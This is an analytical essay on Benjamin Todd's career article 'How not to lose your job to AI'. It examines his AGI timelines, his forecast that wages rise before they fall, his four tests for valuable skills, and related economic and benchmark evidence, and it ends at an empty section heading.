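# Benjamin Todd's "How not to lose your job to AI" and its forecast for work on the way to AGI

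## Benjamin Todd's article and the AI timelines behind it

Benjamin Todd's *How not to lose your job to AI* is a long career advice article that 80,000 Hours published in June 2025. Todd wrote it for workers and students who want to know which skills will gain or lose value as artificial intelligence takes over more paid work. He leaves aside how society as a whole should respond.

Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that helps people find careers that do good and is named after the hours in a typical working life. In a July 2026 interview for SuperDataScience's *How to find solid career ground in the AI era*, Todd said the charity had more than 50 staff, ran on donations and offered free one-to-one advice, a job board with about a thousand postings, research articles, a podcast and a YouTube channel. Todd is its president but has no ongoing responsibilities there. In 2025 the charity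 narrowed its work, announcing that it would put its new effort into the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost any job a person can do at a computer. Its staff thought it plausible that companies would build one by 2030. Some readers objected that a careers service covering many causes would be hard to replace. Todd's article on jobs, from the same year, shares the premise that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030.

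Todd has published the argument in several forms. A copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, is dated 16 June 2025 and has a different title, *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)* (2025). On 31 July the charity's podcast released a 51-minute reading of *How not to lose your job to AI*. In 2026 Todd reworked the text as 80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, a chapter of a book also called *80,000 Hours*. The chapter keeps the thesis and many of the examples, but Todd now discusses good bets for the next ten years instead of five and adds "if that ever happens" after mentioning full automation.

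### The argument in outline

Todd argues that AI lowers the value of the skills it can perform and raises the value of those it can't. Automation makes the economy richer, the tasks that still need people hold back further growth, and employers pay more for them. Average wages therefore rise before they fall. An individual's best strategy is to learn whatever AI is making more valuable and to move on when that changes. In July 2026, Todd told SuperDataScience listeners that "there isn't really solid ground" and that the key bottleneck keeps moving.

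Todd favours six groups of skills: using AI to solve real problems, personal effectiveness (which includes social skills and learning quickly), leadership, communications and taste, getting things done in government, and complex physical skills such as those of a data-centre electrician. He expects them to be worth most when combined with knowledge of a field that AI depends on, such as machine learning, information security or power-plant construction.

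Todd sees a more uncertain future for other skills: coding, applied mathematics and applied science; routine office work such as administration, translation and standard writing; visual creation such as animation; and more predictable physical work, with driving as the main example.

### Terms

AGI, in the sense above, could do almost any job done at a computer and, with capable robots, almost any job at all. The same system could handle payroll and write a legal brief. In spring 2025, Todd's test for AGI was matching people at most knowledge work. By October 2026, it was doing almost all cognitive tasks better than people, a higher bar that AI should reach later.

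Under partial automation, machines do some of the tasks in a job or an economy and people do the rest. In a restaurant, for example, a dishwashing machine cleans the plates, but somebody still has to clear the table. Under full automation, machines can do every economically important task. A restaurant would be fully automated if machines also cleared the tables, cooked, served, calmed angry customers and repaired one another, and an economy would be fully automated if the same were true of every business in it.

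A bottleneck is a task that still needs people and so limits output. However many check-in machines an airport installs, passengers can't board faster than security staff can search their bags. A complement is a skill that becomes more useful as AI improves. For example, better translation software lets a bilingual lawyer check more contracts in a day. A substitute is a skill that AI replaces, such as typing up dictated letters. Elasticity of demand is how much purchases of a product rise when its price falls. Todd gives two examples: people file one tax return a year however cheap filing becomes, but they took far more taxi rides when ride-hailing apps made them cheaper.

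### The 2025 case for AGI by 2030

Todd says little about dates in the jobs article. He assumes that AI will keep improving rapidly for five years, thinks it likely that AI will clearly surpass people at coding within that time, and treats full automation as possible but not certain. He allows that the most open-ended skills might stay beyond AI for decades. He gives his reasoning more fully in an earlier article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, published in March 2025.

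Todd names four drivers of progress there. Companies train larger base models, teach them to reason through reinforcement learning (a kind of trial and error with graded answers), let them think longer about each question, and add memory and tools so that they can work through tasks of many steps as "agents". All four depend on computing power and research talent. The computing power that companies used to train leading models was growing more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms made each unit of it go about three times further each year. Together, these gains produce a twelvefold yearly increase in what Todd calls effective compute. Five years of such growth multiplies the starting figure by about 250,000, which is close to Todd's projection that by around 2028 somebody will have trained a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Effective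 compute grew by the same factor between GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, and GPT-4.

The year 2030 matters because investment, chips, electricity and the supply of researchers can't keep growing at such rates much beyond it. Either AI becomes good enough by then to pay for its own improvement and help carry it out, or progress slows markedly. Todd's October 2026 update of the article, 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, estimates the slowdown. One company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that chip factories need, and even at full capacity it might support only 20% annual growth in world chip production from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, computing power for AI would grow by about 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold a year recently. Progress that used to take two years would take three to five.

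This argument is stronger than extrapolating from test scores because it gives reasons for the trend to continue for a while and then slow. But it can't establish that the models at the end of the trend will amount to AGI. Todd acknowledges that AI might fail at ill-defined work over long periods and remain a tool. In the same month as the jobs article, 80,000 Hours (2025) sent its newsletter subscribers the reasons to expect a longer path to AGI and told them there was a good chance it would not arrive by 2030.

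### Three scenarios and their odds

In a May 2026 interview about the book on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Todd turned to the narrower question of when AI will be able to do AI research and development itself. That moment matters because of a feedback loop. Todd estimates that each company could run the equivalent of perhaps ten million researchers on existing chips, which would enlarge the AI research workforce about a thousandfold. These AI researchers would still have to share a limited stock of chips, but Todd cites an estimate from the research group Forethought that five years of AI progress in a single year is quite plausible.

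Todd sketched three scenarios:

- The people at the leading AI companies are right. An automated AI researcher arrives within a couple of years, and AGI follows around 2028 to 2030.
- The same thing happens more slowly. Growth in computing power falls off, other bottlenecks appear, and the automated researcher slips to the early 2030s.
- The current approach runs out fairly soon, further computing power becomes too expensive, and AI stays on a plateau for what could be several decades.

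Todd gave no odds on these in the interview, and the percentages quoted in it are other people's. In the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2026, Todd talked to forecasters who seemed to have the best track records on AI, and many of them thought there could be a 10% chance of automated AI research that year. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic had put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. Both figures are for the automation of AI research, not of jobs in general. Anthropic builds the systems in question, which gives Clark a close view of them but also an interest in the answer.

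Todd added personal odds in the October 2026 update for 80,000 Hours readers. Assuming nobody imposes a major pause, Todd puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50% and gives very rough weights of 40% to a fast scenario, 30% to a medium one (before 2036) and 30% to everything else, including a long plateau. Todd warns that these estimates can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. For the fast scenario, Todd relies on forecasters who expect an automated coder between 2027 and 2030, and AI that beats experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years after that. Some of the 40% therefore falls in the early 2030s, so it should not be read as the chance of AGI by 2030.

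Other forecasters have also changed their timelines. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalled recording a video on why many experts had longer timelines than a year earlier, but opinion had shifted back towards shorter ones before the video was released. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines that milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI had saturated it by September 2026. An error of that size favours the faster scenarios, though less than it might seem to, because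 mathematics has answers that a computer can check and the plateau scenario is about work that doesn't.

### The charge of naive extrapolation

Zershaaneh Qureshi, who conducted the May interview, asked how fair it is to extend trends in this way. Todd gave the example of Anthropic's revenue, which had grown tenfold a year for three years and grew at an annualised rate of eightyfold in the first quarter of 2026. Todd said three more years of such growth seem to imply something like AGI. Todd also raised the standard joke against this kind of reasoning, in which a baby keeps growing at its first-year rate and is soon ten feet tall. Todd agreed that growth will level off at some point, but said that knowing this is of little use without knowing where, and that it might level off far above human ability.

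The reply answers a critic who assumes that the curve must flatten before AGI, but it gives no positive reason to think that the curve won't. For that, Todd needs the argument about chips, power and researchers. When Qureshi pressed him about computing power, Todd conceded that progress could slow considerably as producing more of it becomes harder.

### Half a percent of a job, then all of it

Todd used arithmetic to show what rapid growth could mean for a single job. The length of the tasks that AI can complete is growing by perhaps as much as eightfold a year, and many other benchmarks improve two-, four- or eightfold. Suppose that AI can do 0.5% of a job in the first year. In a 40-hour week that is 12 minutes of help, which hardly anyone would notice. With eightfold growth, the share rises to 4% in the second year, a little over an hour and a half, and to 32% in the third, nearly 13 hours.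 The formula for the fourth year, 0.5% × 8³, gives 256%, so AI would be able to do the whole job well before then.

These numbers depend on four assumptions. First, growth has to stay constant at the top of Todd's range. Eightfold annual growth takes the share of a job that AI can do from 0.5% to 100% in about two and a half years, but fourfold growth needs nearly four and doubling needs more than seven and a half. Second, that share has to rise as fast as the length of the tasks AI can complete, though these are different quantities. Third, the last tenth of the job must be no harder for AI than the first. Todd's article gives reason to doubt this, because it predicts that messy, long-horizon tasks (work without clear instructions or measurable results, whose success shows only after a long time) will remain hard for AI the longest. If such tasks make up half of a job and AI can't do them,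 the share stops at 50%, however fast it was rising before. Fourth, employers have to use the technology as soon as it works.

If the example is anywhere near right, early employment data will be a poor guide to what comes next. A worker who hands 4% of a job to a machine can produce about 4% more, and changes in interest rates and ordinary turnover can easily hide an effect that small. Payrolls in the second year would look much the same whether AI was about to take on a third of the job or about to stall. Todd accordingly warned that current employment trends might suddenly reverse, but did not add that steady payrolls aren't evidence of a coming surge either. The case for a surge has to rest on what AI can do and how quickly firms adopt it.

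### Narayanan's objection

Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that adoption is the weak link. Arvind Narayanan leads a team at Princeton University that works on evaluating AI agents. The talk was a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul on 9 July 2026. It makes a general argument and does not respond to Todd.

Narayanan argues that no milestone a company reaches in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He draws on the history of technologies such as electricity, where discovering the principles and turning them into things people use were separate stages. He and Sayash Kapoor call their view "AI as normal technology", and by "normal" they mean something on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan allows that a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development,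 could make future effects very different from past ones.

Todd's fast scenario is a discontinuity of this kind, so part of the disagreement is over how likely it is. The rest is over why AI has automated so few jobs so far. In October 2026 Todd argued that AI is still unreliable on long tasks and weak at messy ones, and that this would explain the lack of automation even without slow adoption, legal requirements or a preference for dealing with people. If so, automation should follow fairly soon after AI overcomes these weaknesses. Todd had already suggested in the 80,000 Hours article that an AI able to step straight into a remote worker's role would spread much faster than earlier technologies, because firms could fit it into the way they already work. Narayanan puts more weight on factors other than capability that determine whether anyone deploys a system, which would remain even after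 AI had passed every test. A drop-in remote worker would settle the disagreement, but nobody has built one yet.

Their practical advice is much closer. Narayanan describes people in Silicon Valley who expect AI to replace everything they do and are trying to get rich before it happens. He warns that if AI amplifies human work instead, they will have missed perhaps the best years in history for building agency, taste, judgement and skills that complement AI. Todd takes replacement more seriously but still recommends much the same skills. He argues that partial automation has to come first, and that a worker's next steps are the same whether or not full automation follows.

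## Why Todd expects average wages to rise before they fall

Todd's case for rising wages starts with bank tellers and extends the pattern to the whole economy. He writes in the 80,000 Hours article that when banks brought in cash machines, the number of tellers per branch dropped from 21 to 13. Branches became far cheaper to run, so banks opened many more of them. Tellers spent their time talking to customers instead of counting money, and total teller employment grew for two decades until online banking reversed the trend.

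National teller employment did hold up, but extra urban branches can't be the whole reason. If each branch employs 13 tellers instead of 21, banks need 62% more branches to keep the total level. The figures go back to James Bessen of Boston University. In *Toil and Technology*, Bessen (2015) reported that tellers per branch fell from 20 to 13 in the average urban market between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches grew by 43%. Together, these figures imply about 7% fewer tellers in urban branches. Todd's figure of 21 matches a spoken version of the story, quoted in Religion & Liberty Online's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*.

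The new branches also had a cause other than cash machines. *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) quotes the economist David Autor, who says that the number of urban branches rose by more than 40% and that deregulation encouraged the increase. Oks adds that tellers became a smaller share of all US workers even while their number grew. Todd presents the example as a case of cash machines raising employment, but it doesn't show that they did. It does show that a technology can remove more than a third of the labour in each branch without removing a third of the jobs, and that the remaining tasks can become more important.

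Bessen's power loom example is better evidence that cheaper products can create jobs. In the 19th century, looms eliminated 98% of the labour needed for a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weavers increased, so output must have grown more than fiftyfold. But wages can take much longer to rise than employment. Bessen also notes that factory wages stagnated for decades during the Industrial Revolution, until employers had standardised the new skills.

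The number of full-time tellers in the United States later fell from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022, by Oks's count. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, the country had more than 90,000 bank branches at the 2010 peak and has lost roughly 20,000 since. Todd sees this as the same process going further, with thorough automation destroying the jobs that partial automation had preserved. Oks, who is answering a remark by US Vice President J. D. Vance and not Todd, argues that banking apps reduced the need for tellers by letting customers bank without visiting a branch, not by automating the rest of a teller's job. This matters for Todd's advice, because a teller who had moved from counting cash to building relationships with customers had made the right move by Todd's standards and could still lose the job when the branch closed.

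### What happens to jobs when a worker becomes more productive

Todd's other main example is the radiologist, whom people have long expected AI to replace. In the May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that radiologist employment was up and that average pay in the United States was around $500,000 a year. He said radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images. They also talk to patients, coordinate with colleagues and work out whether to trust a scan from a faulty machine. Faster image analysis therefore makes them only 20% or 30% more productive.

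Suppose that radiologists spend 36% of their time on images and that AI halves it. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 82, so each radiologist can do 22% more. Suppose also that competition brings the price down in step, to 82% of its old level. The effect on jobs then depends on the elasticity of demand:

| Elasticity of demand | Change in scans | Change in radiologists needed |
|---|---|---|
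| 0.5 | up 10% | down 9% |
| 1 | up 22% | none |
| 2 | up 49% | up 22% |

Zershaaneh Qureshi asked Todd in the interview why an employer whose staff had become more productive wouldn't lay some of them off and produce the same amount as before. Todd replied that companies try to maximise total profit, and can usually increase it by selling more. A marketer who costs $50,000 and brings in $30,000 isn't worth hiring, but becomes worth hiring if AI raises that revenue to $60,000. Todd made an exception for work such as accounting, where demand is nearly fixed.

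Todd and Qureshi can both be right, depending on the industry. Hospitals as a group cut staff at an elasticity of 0.5, as Qureshi suspected, and hire at an elasticity of 2. Todd's answer also holds only if the price falls or the quality improves. If an insurer or a government fixes the price and patients want no more scans than before, hospitals can do the same work with 18% fewer radiologists.

Pay may not rise even when employment grows. In the example, each radiologist does 22% more work at a price 18% lower, and so brings in as much money as before. Pay rises only if hospitals want more radiologists than they can find. At an elasticity of 2 they would, and they would have to outbid one another because training takes years. In taxi driving, by contrast, the 80,000 Hours book chapter reports that ride-hailing apps made it so much easier to become a driver that the number of drivers tripled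 and their wages fell by about 20%.

### From one job to the whole economy

If AI took over all of the image reading, a radiologist's output would rise by 56%, and better image reading couldn't raise it further. In general, if tasks have to be done in fixed proportions and machines do a share *s* of the work, people who spend all their time on the rest can produce at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as much as before. Automating half the work can double output per person, automating 90% can multiply it by ten, and automating 99% by a hundred.

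Todd expects wages to rise with output, because when automation makes some products cheaper, people spend the savings on things AI can't yet provide, and workers move to the jobs where pay is rising. He cites farming as a precedent. It once employed almost everyone and now employs a couple of percent of people in rich countries, where incomes are around 100 times higher. South Korea made much of this transition in a single generation.

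For AI, Todd cites an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that studies the economics of AI, that about a third of work tasks can be done remotely and that automating all of them would increase GDP between two and ten times. Todd infers that wages for the other tasks would probably rise by about as much. The formula above gives a much smaller gain, because removing a third of the work multiplies output by only 1.5. Output can reach Epoch's range only if people can substitute plentiful remote work for some of the scarce in-person work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when the two kinds of work must be used in fixed proportions. At an elasticity of one half, unlimited machine labour in a third of all tasks would multiply output by 2.25, near the bottom of the range. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how easily remote work can replace in-person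 work.

### Epoch's model of automation

The tenfold rise in wages that Todd describes comes from a larger Epoch model, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which *GATE* (2025) sets out in full. In the model, society invests in chips, data centres and research, which increases effective compute. This lets AI do more tasks and lets more copies of it run at once. Output then grows, and part of it funds further investment.

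The model orders all the tasks in the economy from simple to complex, and AI automates them in that order. Above a starting threshold, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks. For example, if full automation needs 100,000 times the threshold amount, each tenfold increase automates a fifth of the tasks people did at the start. The number of "digital workers" on an automated task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the amount needed to do the work of one person on that task.

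The model then combines the tasks into output, with an elasticity of substitution below one. Even a very large amount of one task can't make up for a shortage of another, so the tasks that still need people limit total output. By default, workers who lose a task to AI move immediately and without difficulty to the remaining ones. As fewer tasks remain, more people work on each, and those tasks limit output less.

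In the run that Todd describes, AI can do 10% of economically important tasks in 2026 and all of them in the early 2030s. Wages rise about tenfold until around 2037 and then crash. They keep rising for several years after AI can do all the tasks because it takes time to build enough chips to put it to work. Todd said in May 2026 that he didn't think AI had reached the 10% mark yet, though it was maybe not far off.

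Todd's chart shows the marginal product of human labour, which is the extra output from one more worker. This equals the wage if employers compete freely for staff, but in a real economy firms with market power can pay less. According to *GATE*, the current version of the model can't produce prices, wages or interest rates because it has no markets. Instead, it calculates what an all-knowing planner would do to maximise people's consumption over time.

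The model's other simplifications bias its results in both directions. In the default run, workers change jobs instantly and at no cost, which makes the results for the transition optimistic, while in the alternative setting displaced workers never find another task. The model also leaves out new tasks for people and technological progress outside AI, which probably makes its growth figures too low. It treats physical and mental tasks alike, although robots lag behind chatbots. The modellers assumed that full automation eventually arrives because they wanted to study the transition to AGI, so the wage crash in the model is not evidence that full automation will happen.

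Epoch AI warns that the model's results depend on its assumptions and aren't Epoch's forecasts. It recommends the model for studying general patterns and calls the numerical predictions "substantially more uncertain and unreliable". The hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode on the model, were startled that the model's default scenario had the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, compared with about 3% in a normal year. The tenfold rise and the date of 2037 therefore deserve little weight. The prediction that wages rise and then fall is more robust, because it follows from bottlenecks that tighten and then disappear.

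### Why the last 1% matters so much

Todd says that if people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages in the same model never crash. A toy economy shows how one percentage point can make such a difference, a result Qureshi found baffling.

Suppose making one unit of output takes one hour of each of 100 different tasks. Without machines, that is 100 hours of human work. If machines do 99 of the tasks at almost no cost, each unit takes only one hour of human work, so the same population can produce a hundred times as much. Workers are then scarce relative to machines, so employers compete for them, and wages can rise almost a hundredfold too.

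Then somebody builds a machine for the hundredth task. If it does an hour's work for $2, no employer has a reason to pay a person more than $2 for that hour, however rich the economy has become. If the machine's cost falls to 20 cents, so does the most a person can earn for the same work. Output no longer depends on the number of workers, and the extra income goes to whoever owns the machines, the energy and the land.

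Two of Todd's descriptions also don't match the toy model. He says that with 1% of tasks left, wages "increase indefinitely", but in the toy model they stop rising at a hundred times their old level. Wages in Epoch's model should level off too, since it holds all other technology constant, and the chart description in the 80,000 Hours chapter says that wages rise rapidly, then even out and stay high. The chapter also says that wages crash "to zero" under full automation. They would instead fall to the cost of the computing power and equipment that a person's work saves, which could be very low but isn't zero.

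The toy model assumes that machines cost nothing in the 99% case, that everybody can do the one remaining task, and that energy and materials never run short. Most importantly, it assumes that the hundredth task stays indispensable. Companies have the most reason to automate a task, or design it out of their products, when it holds back the entire economy and pays a hundred times today's wages, much as banking apps let customers do without the branch. Todd makes a similar point in a footnote to the 80,000 Hours article, where he says that society might not be willing to keep paying for a human judge if an AI judge were almost free, instant and demonstrably more accurate.

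### Could wages fall sooner, or not at all?

Economists have argued about wages under AGI without addressing Todd, and several of the main contributions came out before his article.

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, explains why producing more doesn't guarantee earning more. If AI helps a worker make three times as many of a product but the price falls to a quarter, the worker earns 25% less. Something like this happened to horses when engines made food and transport so cheap that what a horse could produce became worth less than its upkeep.

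Maxwell Tabarrok nevertheless expects people to do better than horses. Engines were better than horses by about the same margin at everything horses did, whereas AI might do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists. People can therefore specialise where AI's advantage is smallest. Unlike horses, they can also use new technology, such as tractors. And people own the machines and will spend some of the proceeds on things other people make. Tabarrok says this argument would be undermined by robots of roughly human intelligence that were cheap enough to take many jobs but not clever enough to speed up technological progress.

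Todd was replying in part to Matthew Barnett, who argued for Epoch AI that AGI could plausibly push wages below subsistence level within 100 years. Barnett reasons from diminishing returns: AGI adds a vast number of workers, and unless factories, equipment and land grow as fast, each additional worker produces less. In a standard textbook model where a third of income goes to capital, a thousandfold increase in workers with no new capital cuts the wage by 90%. New investment would gradually reverse this fall, and faster innovation could more than offset it, as Barnett accepts. He calls the argument "not airtight" and limits it to wages, since people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

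In an earlier post, Tabarrok (2025, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*) relied on comparative advantage, the idea that even someone better at everything gains by concentrating on what they do best and trading for the rest. Readers pointed out that this guarantees people some work, but not enough pay to eat. The objection is sound, and it also limits the later argument about specialisation. If an hour of AI costs $1 and does as much as two hours of an economist's work, the economist can charge at most 50 cents an hour. Whether people can live on their wages after full automation depends on how cheap AI labour becomes, and Tabarrok gives no reason to think it will stay expensive.

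Cheap AI labour would also make the economy much richer, so Phil Trammell's title, *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, is a fair summary of the dispute. The average wage is output per person multiplied by the share of output that goes to workers. Tabarrok puts that share at 50–60% for the past 200 years. Suppose full automation multiplies output per person by 20. If the workers' share falls from 60% to 6%, wages double. If it falls to 1%, they drop by two-thirds. Trammell guesses that even if wages hold up, most people will eventually live on investments or redistribution. Todd's article links to Trammell's post, so his view of full automation is less settled than the chart of a sudden crash suggests.

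Todd's claim that wages will rise first is also open to question. If AI displaces office workers faster than companies can build the workshops, vehicles and tools to employ them elsewhere, those workers will crowd into physical jobs and pull down pay there, even while plenty of tasks still need people. This can't happen in Epoch's default run, because every displaced worker immediately finds a useful task. Partial automation makes higher average wages possible, and likely if workers can move to other work, but the theory doesn't guarantee them.

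### What an average leaves out

Todd has become more cautious. The web version of the article says that average wages "will" increase before they fall, the audio version for 80,000 Hours says "will most likely", and the book says "likely". The later wording is closer to what the models support.

Even if the forecast is right and average wages rise, a particular worker's pay may fall. Suppose ten people each earn $50,000. If automation cuts the pay of seven to $40,000 and raises the pay of the other three to $100,000, the average goes up by 16% while most of the group is worse off. Bessen found a milder version of this among American graphic designers. As work moved from print to the web and then to phones, the top tenth taught themselves the new tools and earned six-figure salaries, but the median designer's wage had stagnated for 30 years. Employers wanted the new skills but had little reason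 to train people who might leave, and schools were still teaching print design.

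## Four tests for which skills gain value, checked against AI progress

Even if average pay rises, the gains will go mainly to people whose skills are in short supply. In the 80,000 Hours article, Todd offers four tests for finding such skills. A skill is likely to gain value if it is hard for AI, if companies need it to deploy AI, if it produces something people would buy far more of, or if other people can't learn it quickly. Todd looks for skills that pass at least two of these tests and ideally all four. The 2026 book chapter, part of 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful*, adds that a skill should already be valuable.

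### What makes a task hard for AI

Language models start by learning to predict text from the internet, so they do well at tasks with many examples online. These include much of therapy and medical diagnosis, which people need years to learn. No comparable dataset exists for physical movement, and gathering one means building robots and having them move around. Todd therefore expects surgery and plumbing to be automated later than translation.

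Developers then improve the models through reinforcement learning, a process of graded trial and error that works best when the grades are quick, cheap and reliable. If a computer can check a piece of code in one second, a single machine can grade 86,400 attempts a day. Todd contrasts this with building a company, where success takes years to show and the judgement calls have no obviously correct answers. A developer who had to wait five years for each grade would learn very little, and couldn't tell which of a founder's thousands of decisions had mattered. AI should therefore get better at messy, long-horizon work later than at mathematics or coding. Todd's everyday example of such work in 2025 was getting shelves installed in an office, which involves planning, hiring somebody and checking the work.

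Even where AI can do a task, people may want a human involved. The law holds a chartered engineer responsible for certain decisions, doctors' professional bodies control who may practise, and many parents would rather have a human nanny. Todd isn't sure how much protection this gives. Most couples would prefer live musicians at their wedding, but they play a recording because it costs much less.

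Robots are also scarce. Todd estimates that automating all manual work would take about a billion of them, while factories produce only millions. Even with perfect robot software, people would still do manual jobs for some time.

### Demand, training time and the two examples

Companies that deploy AI need people to choose the problem, write clear instructions, catch errors and take responsibility for the result. They also need chips, secure computer systems and data centres. All of this becomes more valuable as AI improves. Todd applies the demand test when he contrasts taxi rides with tax returns. He illustrates the learning test by comparing a waiter in an expensive restaurant with an electrician who specialises in data centres. Customers may well keep wanting human waiters, but many people can learn the job quickly, which limits how far pay can rise. Training an electrician takes much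 longer. Electricians in Virginia, where companies are building many data centres, earn 37% more than the national average, although that figure alone doesn't show how much of the difference is due to data centres.

Todd's example of a skill that should hold its value without gaining much is making bespoke Neapolitan suits. AI can't easily replace a tailor from a long line of tailors, but better AI doesn't increase anyone's need for one either. Todd expects the tailor's pay to keep pace with incomes in general. Yet the skill passes three of his four tests when they are applied literally. Besides being hard for AI to replace, the craft is slow to learn, and demand for handmade suits should grow because Todd expects rich owners of capital to spend more on luxuries.

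Directing AI agents also passes three of the four tests. Deciding what the agents should work on is messy, companies need somebody to do it, and the agents can produce software or research that people want more of. The skill is weakest on training time, because Todd says anyone can develop it by using the latest tools at work.

Yet Todd expects only the person directing agents to gain relative to the rest of the economy, and the number of tests passed doesn't explain why. Skills that are hard for AI and slow to learn have fewer competitors. Skills that are necessary for AI, or that make something people want much more of, attract new demand. A skill needs some protection from competition and some new demand, because either adds little value without the other. How fast demand grows also matters. Orders for suits grow with the incomes of the rich, while the need for people to direct agents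 grows with the number of agents and what they can do.

### The favoured and the uncertain skills

Leadership fits the tests best. Todd considers management, entrepreneurship and strategy hard for AI, more powerful with its help, useful almost without limit and in short supply. The value of knowing how to get things done in government depends more on people wanting human decision-makers and on officials adopting AI slowly. In communications, AI makes content easy to produce, so good taste and an audience's trust become the scarce inputs. Complex physical work gains value because robots and movement data are scarce, and AI also creates demand for it in data-centre construction. Personal effectiveness fits the tests less well, and Todd includes it mainly because it multiplies the value of a person's other skills.

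Most of the skills Todd calls uncertain do badly on the test of being hard for AI. Computers can check code and much of applied mathematics immediately. The internet is full of translations and standard documents. Image generators were already good in 2025, though they struggled to follow detailed instructions. Driving takes place in a more predictable setting than plumbing. Todd still considers these skills uncertain because some may pass the demand test. For example, cheaper software could make many more projects worth doing. He thought a month or two spent learning to code might even have become more valuable, while years spent on it had perhaps become less so.

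### Higher pay with fewer jobs

A skill can gain value while the number of people paid to use it falls. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson tracked how the tasks in 303 US occupations changed from 1980 to 2018. They measured expertise by how specialised the vocabulary in a task's description was. They were challenging the common view that automation simply displaces workers, not replying to Todd.

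Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving accounting clerks with complex reconciliations and problem-solving. Fewer people qualified for the job, and pay rose. For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over the tracking and price calculations that had required training, leaving mainly counting and stocking. More people qualified, and pay fell. The ride-hailing figures from the 80,000 Hours chapter follow the same pattern.

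| Occupation | Pay per worker | Number of workers | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | up 39% | down 32% | down 5% |
| Inventory clerks | down 13% | up 175% | up 139% |
| Taxi drivers after ride-hailing | down about 20% | tripled | up about 140% |

The last column multiplies the other two and assumes that hours per worker stayed the same, which may not be true of drivers. Taxi rides pass Todd's demand test, and on these figures total pay more than doubled, but it was spread over three times as many drivers. Accounting clerks' remaining skills became more valuable, but almost a third of the jobs disappeared, so a student who had picked the occupation for its rising pay would have competed for a shrinking number of jobs.

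Autor and Thompson ask whether AI takes over the easy or the difficult part of a job, a question Todd's tests leave out. Proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but a core skill for an editorial assistant, so the same software could make the professor's remaining work more expert and the assistant's less so. Todd comes close to this point in the book when he suggests that nurses with AI advice might do work that used to require a doctor.

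### Software tasks: from an hour to a week

In June 2025 Todd wrote that AI could do only about one-hour tasks in software engineering, its strongest field, which was about right. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long tasks take human experts, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) gives METR's figure for OpenAI's o3 model as 1 hour 32 minutes, or 20 minutes if the model has to succeed 80% of the time.

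In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the task length for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. Going from an hour and a half to 40 hours is a 27-fold increase.

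The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that allowing for errors in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder for AI than the step from 3 to 30 minutes, though both are tenfold increases. The recent gains have therefore come in the harder range.

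Todd's one-hour limit is out of date for self-contained, automatically scored software tasks, but it is still much more accurate for ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares AI with people who know as little about a project as a new hire, and reports that agents do worse on messier tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time-horizon projections with data from inside AI companies. One projection had AI completing 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure for real research work at OpenAI, which implies a real figure of about 12 minutes.

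Naam's targets include an extrapolation that Todd posted on X, but not the jobs article. The 80% threshold is severe for office work. If a fifth of the requests were impossible, no model could meet it, however short the tasks, and Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he received. AI looks better at a lower threshold. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Todd's claim that messiness holds AI back has held up better than his numerical forecast.

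Todd's other example was the video game Pokémon, which is open-ended and takes days to play. He wrote in the 2025 article that AI played it worse than most seven-year-olds. He raised the age to ten in the book chapter, but even that comparison describes 2025 models.

### Insight, research taste and forecasting

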